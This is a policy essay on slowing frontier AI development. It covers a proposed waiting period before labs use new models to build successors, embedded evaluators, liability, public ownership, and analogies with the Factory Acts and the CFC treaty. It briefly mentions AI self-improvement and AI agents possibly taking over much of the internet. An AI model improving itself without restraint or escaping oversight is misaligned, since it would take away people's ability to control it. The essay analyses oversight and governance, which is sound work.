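1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model, including before they use it internally.
2. Outside bodies test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the labs.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without restraint.
5. The industry paces the frontier as a whole.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model, because only a law could bind every lab.

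The speed limit would be a waiting period. Amodei recommended that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. The table shows the effect if a lab could do no useful research while it waited. In reality it could continue research with its older models, so the effect would be smaller.

| Time to build a new model | Models a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
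|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4.0 |

A two-week wait hardly matters at anything like today's pace, but it would matter a great deal if AI could design its own successor in a day, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. If so, the gap roughly measures how much longer a wait one lab would accept under a common rule than it will adopt alone. But Amodei has said the wait may get longer, and a company might start with a short one for practical reasons.

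In the same essay, Amodei called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", since the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders of its capabilities work, to safety and security. Its shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, after dipping below their offer price the week before, The Straits Times reports. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but like the example of Gardner's mills, it suggests that a firm can restrain itself a little without being punished.

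Other companies joined in within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws, only the voluntary White House Accord.

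### Sacks's objections

In September David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the labs that they needed no law, because they were the frontier and could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. He added that they should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union had already chosen liability. From December 9 it treats software as a product whose maker can owe damages for a defect even if the maker was not careless.

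The Blackburn agreement is evidence against Sacks's first point, since the strongest firms there used a voluntary limit to grow at the expense of the others. But a handful of labs could watch one another far more easily than a town full of mill owners could. The economists Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms may hold back voluntarily if each can see what the other is doing and the danger to their profits is large enough. What Sacks is asking for could therefore work, but it isn't something to rely on.

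Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what they own. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even Anthropic's $131 billion in cash might not cover that. A company has too little reason to prevent damage it could not pay for, and no court could compensate anyone for extinction.

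Sacks's best-known accusation is regulatory capture. After the November essay, he wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", whereas businesses that build many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

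Marx wrote that the Factory Acts strengthened large firms and sped up the ruin of small workshops, which could not afford the space and machinery that the law made necessary. The 26 potters who petitioned Parliament owned large works, so their request may have been both humane and good for business. Even if the law helped their businesses, it also got children out of the potteries earlier in the evening.

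A waiting period for frontier models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI but not a company that adapts a small model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Exempting more companies to answer Sacks would therefore leave more of that danger unaddressed.

Amodei compares evaluators inside labs to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Dave Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Britain's factory inspectors could take owners to court, but they achieved little while other owners sat as magistrates. An evaluator whom the lab has invited in can do less than those inspectors could. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, since they would give the evaluators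 legal backing.

### The left's disagreement

Writers on the left agree that profit drives AI companies, but they disagree about the danger, whether the people warning about it are sincere, and who could stop it.

Wittekindt thinks the warnings rest on a mistake. In his account, language models have improved because companies used exponentially more computing power and data, and the models' abilities come from the human knowledge in that data. He describes AI as the product of humanity's collective labour, which a few monopolies have taken without payment. If he is right, an AI cannot make itself ever more intelligent, and a pause would address an imaginary danger while leaving the monopolies in place.

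The premise about data is partly right, since the models did learn from human writing, but this doesn't mean they can do only what their sources did. Villarreal points out that by October 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He concedes that most of these results came from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them, but much human research does the same. An AI researcher that only recombined known methods very quickly could still improve the next model.

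The World Socialist Web Site accepts that the dangers of increasingly powerful AI are real but distrusts the alarm about them. In its *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), Andre Damon compares the coverage that followed Coxon's resignation to the warnings about a "mushroom cloud" before the invasion of Iraq. He argues that the government and the media have turned a genuine warning into an emergency, which will tie AI more closely to American military aims and put it beyond democratic control. He calls embedded evaluators a form of self-policing designed to prevent binding regulation.

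Events since then have given this view mixed support. Eleven weeks later Amodei asked for binding regulation, which would be odd if he were trying to prevent it, though a company can safely request a law it does not expect to pass. Damon's worry about the security services has more support. That summer the government had already used export controls, a tool of foreign policy, to decide which models people could use. Damon and Sacks both suspect that the labs' fear is convenient for the labs, but this leads Damon to want public control and Sacks to want less regulation.

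The journalist Garrison Lovely takes the risk of extinction seriously and blames the pursuit of profit for it. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), his cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's remark that "we should not resist succession" by machines. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely distinguishes researchers who fear extinction from those who study present harms such as bias, and both from investors such as Marc Andreessen, who want AI developed faster. Lovely sees the important conflict as one between very large companies that want more powerful and profitable models and the civil society groups that stand in their way. People worried about bias and people worried about extinction can therefore support the same laws.

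This is the left-wing position most favourable to a pause, and it fits well with the history of the Factory Acts, which Tory landowners and Chartist weavers supported for different reasons. Its weakness is that the groups want different things. An audit for bias would not slow a training run, and a halt to training would leave biased systems in use.

Villarreal thinks that the arrival of machines as capable as humans will begin a new phase of class struggle with a new economic logic. Workers won the shorter hours of the Factory Acts partly because the mills could not run without them. If such machines can do most work, workers will have lost much of that power, so they would need to win any similar limits before then.

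### Labour and data centres

Some Marxists look outside the labs for a force that could impose limits. Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2026) presents AI as the latest stage of a long struggle between capital's drive to automate and workers' resistance to exploitation. Workers have won a few limits by striking. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Such contracts restrict how employers use AI, but they slow the development of stronger models only by making them slightly less profitable.

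Opponents of data centres try to limit the physical resources that AI training depends on. Training needs buildings, electricity and water, and local residents can object to all three. A county that refuses a data centre mostly sends it to another county, but a national limit would act as a common rule, because it would restrict the computing power available to every lab. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, called for a national moratorium on new data centres. It would leave existing centres running, and scarce computing power would go to the labs that could pay most, so it might slow the industry and strengthen its leaders.

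Levi (2026), in *Anti-AI Manifesto*, also complains that almost four years into the AI boom there is neither a genuine movement against AI nor the organisation to support one. Levi offers the manifesto as a remedy.

### Whether AI resembles the factories

Britain could limit working hours because Parliament governed every mill in the country, and it did so without waiting for a treaty. British cotton led the world, and the industry kept growing after the limits took effect. The United States has a similar lead in computing power, which makes a brief national limit on AI development feasible, although officials who cite competition with China would reject a long one.

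The American government has also shown that it can make frontier labs hold a model back. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency. It restricted who could use finished models but left the companies free to train new ones, so it did not slow the race.

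Inspection would be possible but harder than in a mill. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, so a limit on computing power is the closest equivalent to the factory clock. A waiting period is harder to enforce, like the ten-hour limit before 1850, because outsiders cannot see whether a lab is using its new model to write ordinary software or to improve the next model. The same engineers may do both in an afternoon. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires someone inside the lab who has access to its records and can report to an authority the lab does not choose.

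The biggest difference is who wants the limit. Mill workers suffered physically from a 15-hour day and knew exactly what they would gain from a shorter one. The danger from advanced AI is harder to organise around because it is uncertain, partly in the future and spread over everyone. The labs' own staff are best placed to act, since they could refuse to work on a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen mention reports that some staff want to stop training new models altogether. But unlike the children who worked in potteries, many of them also own shares in the companies they would be stopping.

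A lack of popular pressure may explain why Washington has moved so slowly. In September ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the executives' appeals. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The Factory Acts suggest that employers' petitions succeed when they come late in a long campaign by others. By 1863 workers had been pressing for shorter hours for decades, and the textile mills had shown that an industry could survive shorter hours.

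For a limit to hold, companies also need other ways to profit. Mill owners whose working hours were limited could still compete by using faster machines, and AI companies barred from training stronger models could still sell their existing ones, make them cheaper and build products around them. But the comparison is imperfect, because working hours were only one source of a mill's profit, whereas investors in a frontier lab are paying for greater capability. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a government that limited capability would risk a crash that damaged many people's pensions.

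The other outlets for competition could also undermine a limit on computing power. When the Factory Acts restricted working hours, owners turned to better machinery. Similarly, a computing limit would push labs to get more capability out of each chip. If they succeeded, models would keep getting stronger while every lab obeyed the law, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Above all, factory reformers had time. Thirty-one years passed between the first Factory Act and the first one with inspectors, and another 31 before the law covered the potteries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. Parliament learned from each failed law how employers had evaded it, and this slow process was tolerable when the result was more years of overwork. It would not be tolerable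 with AI if the first serious failure left no chance to correct the law.

### Public ownership

If private competition is the problem, a government could take over the labs and run them as one. This would remove much of the pressure within the country. Labs would no longer rush out models to beat domestic rivals or hide safety findings from them, and one safety team would have everyone's results. In Gan's race model, the only pressure left on a single lab is its ordinary impatience for profit, and a public lab might not have even that.

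Marxists have never agreed that state ownership is enough. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1878 that a state which takes over industry becomes the national capitalist, while the workers still work for wages. He mocked people who called every nationalisation socialist, because Napoleon's state tobacco monopoly would then count as socialism. A government that owned the AI labs and relied on their earnings would have its own reasons to push for growth.

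The United States has tried public ownership of a dangerous technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme. No private company could own a reactor. There was no commercial race in nuclear technology, but the arms race accelerated, and the commission itself produced the warheads. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, partly because it feared that other countries would lead in nuclear power.

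Conflicting duties can also endanger safety within a single country. The commission had to both promote nuclear energy and regulate its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that owned the only frontier lab would need an inspector independent of the ministry in charge of the lab, just as Lancashire needed inspectors who were not mill owners.

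The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* argues that socialists have usually treated technology as a neutral instrument in the wrong hands. AI may not be neutral. A lab built to replace human labour in general might keep pursuing that goal under public managers, because its staff, data and measures of success would all still be geared towards it. Changing the owner would help only if the new owner also changed the lab's purpose.

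Public ownership would probably end the race between American companies but not the race between states. It might still make an agreement between states easier. Governments can bargain over what they own, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles, while a president who promises to slow down private labs must first get a law through Congress. A common rule for private labs would bring many of the same benefits with less upheaval, but the labs would still exist and could spend money to weaken the rule.

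### How governments restricted CFCs

A Marxist who believes that no pause is possible under capitalism has to explain the case of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The producers disputed this for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and American companies opposed further rules that would bind them but not their European competitors.

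In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year the American CFC industry backed an international limit, for much the same reason as the Staffordshire potters. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the Soviet Union followed in December. The signatories agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to end it. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer countries had set up a fund to help pay for the change. World production of CFCs has since fallen almost to nothing.

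The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is strong evidence that capitalist governments can stop a profitable and dangerous activity, even during a cold war. This was easier because DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. Frontier labs earn nearly all their revenue from their models, and nobody has a substitute that gives customers the benefits of more capable AI without the capability.

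The countries could also check on each other without permission, because CFCs collect in the air. When emissions of one type began to rise after 2012, scientists on other continents noticed, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after a crackdown. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or reliable reports from the data centres.

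Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from its members or sell to them, which gave them a reason to join. Access to the best chips could give countries a similar reason to join an AI agreement, since so few companies can make them. But the United States already withholds many of its best chips from China, so it would have to offer to sell them to China again to use them as an inducement.
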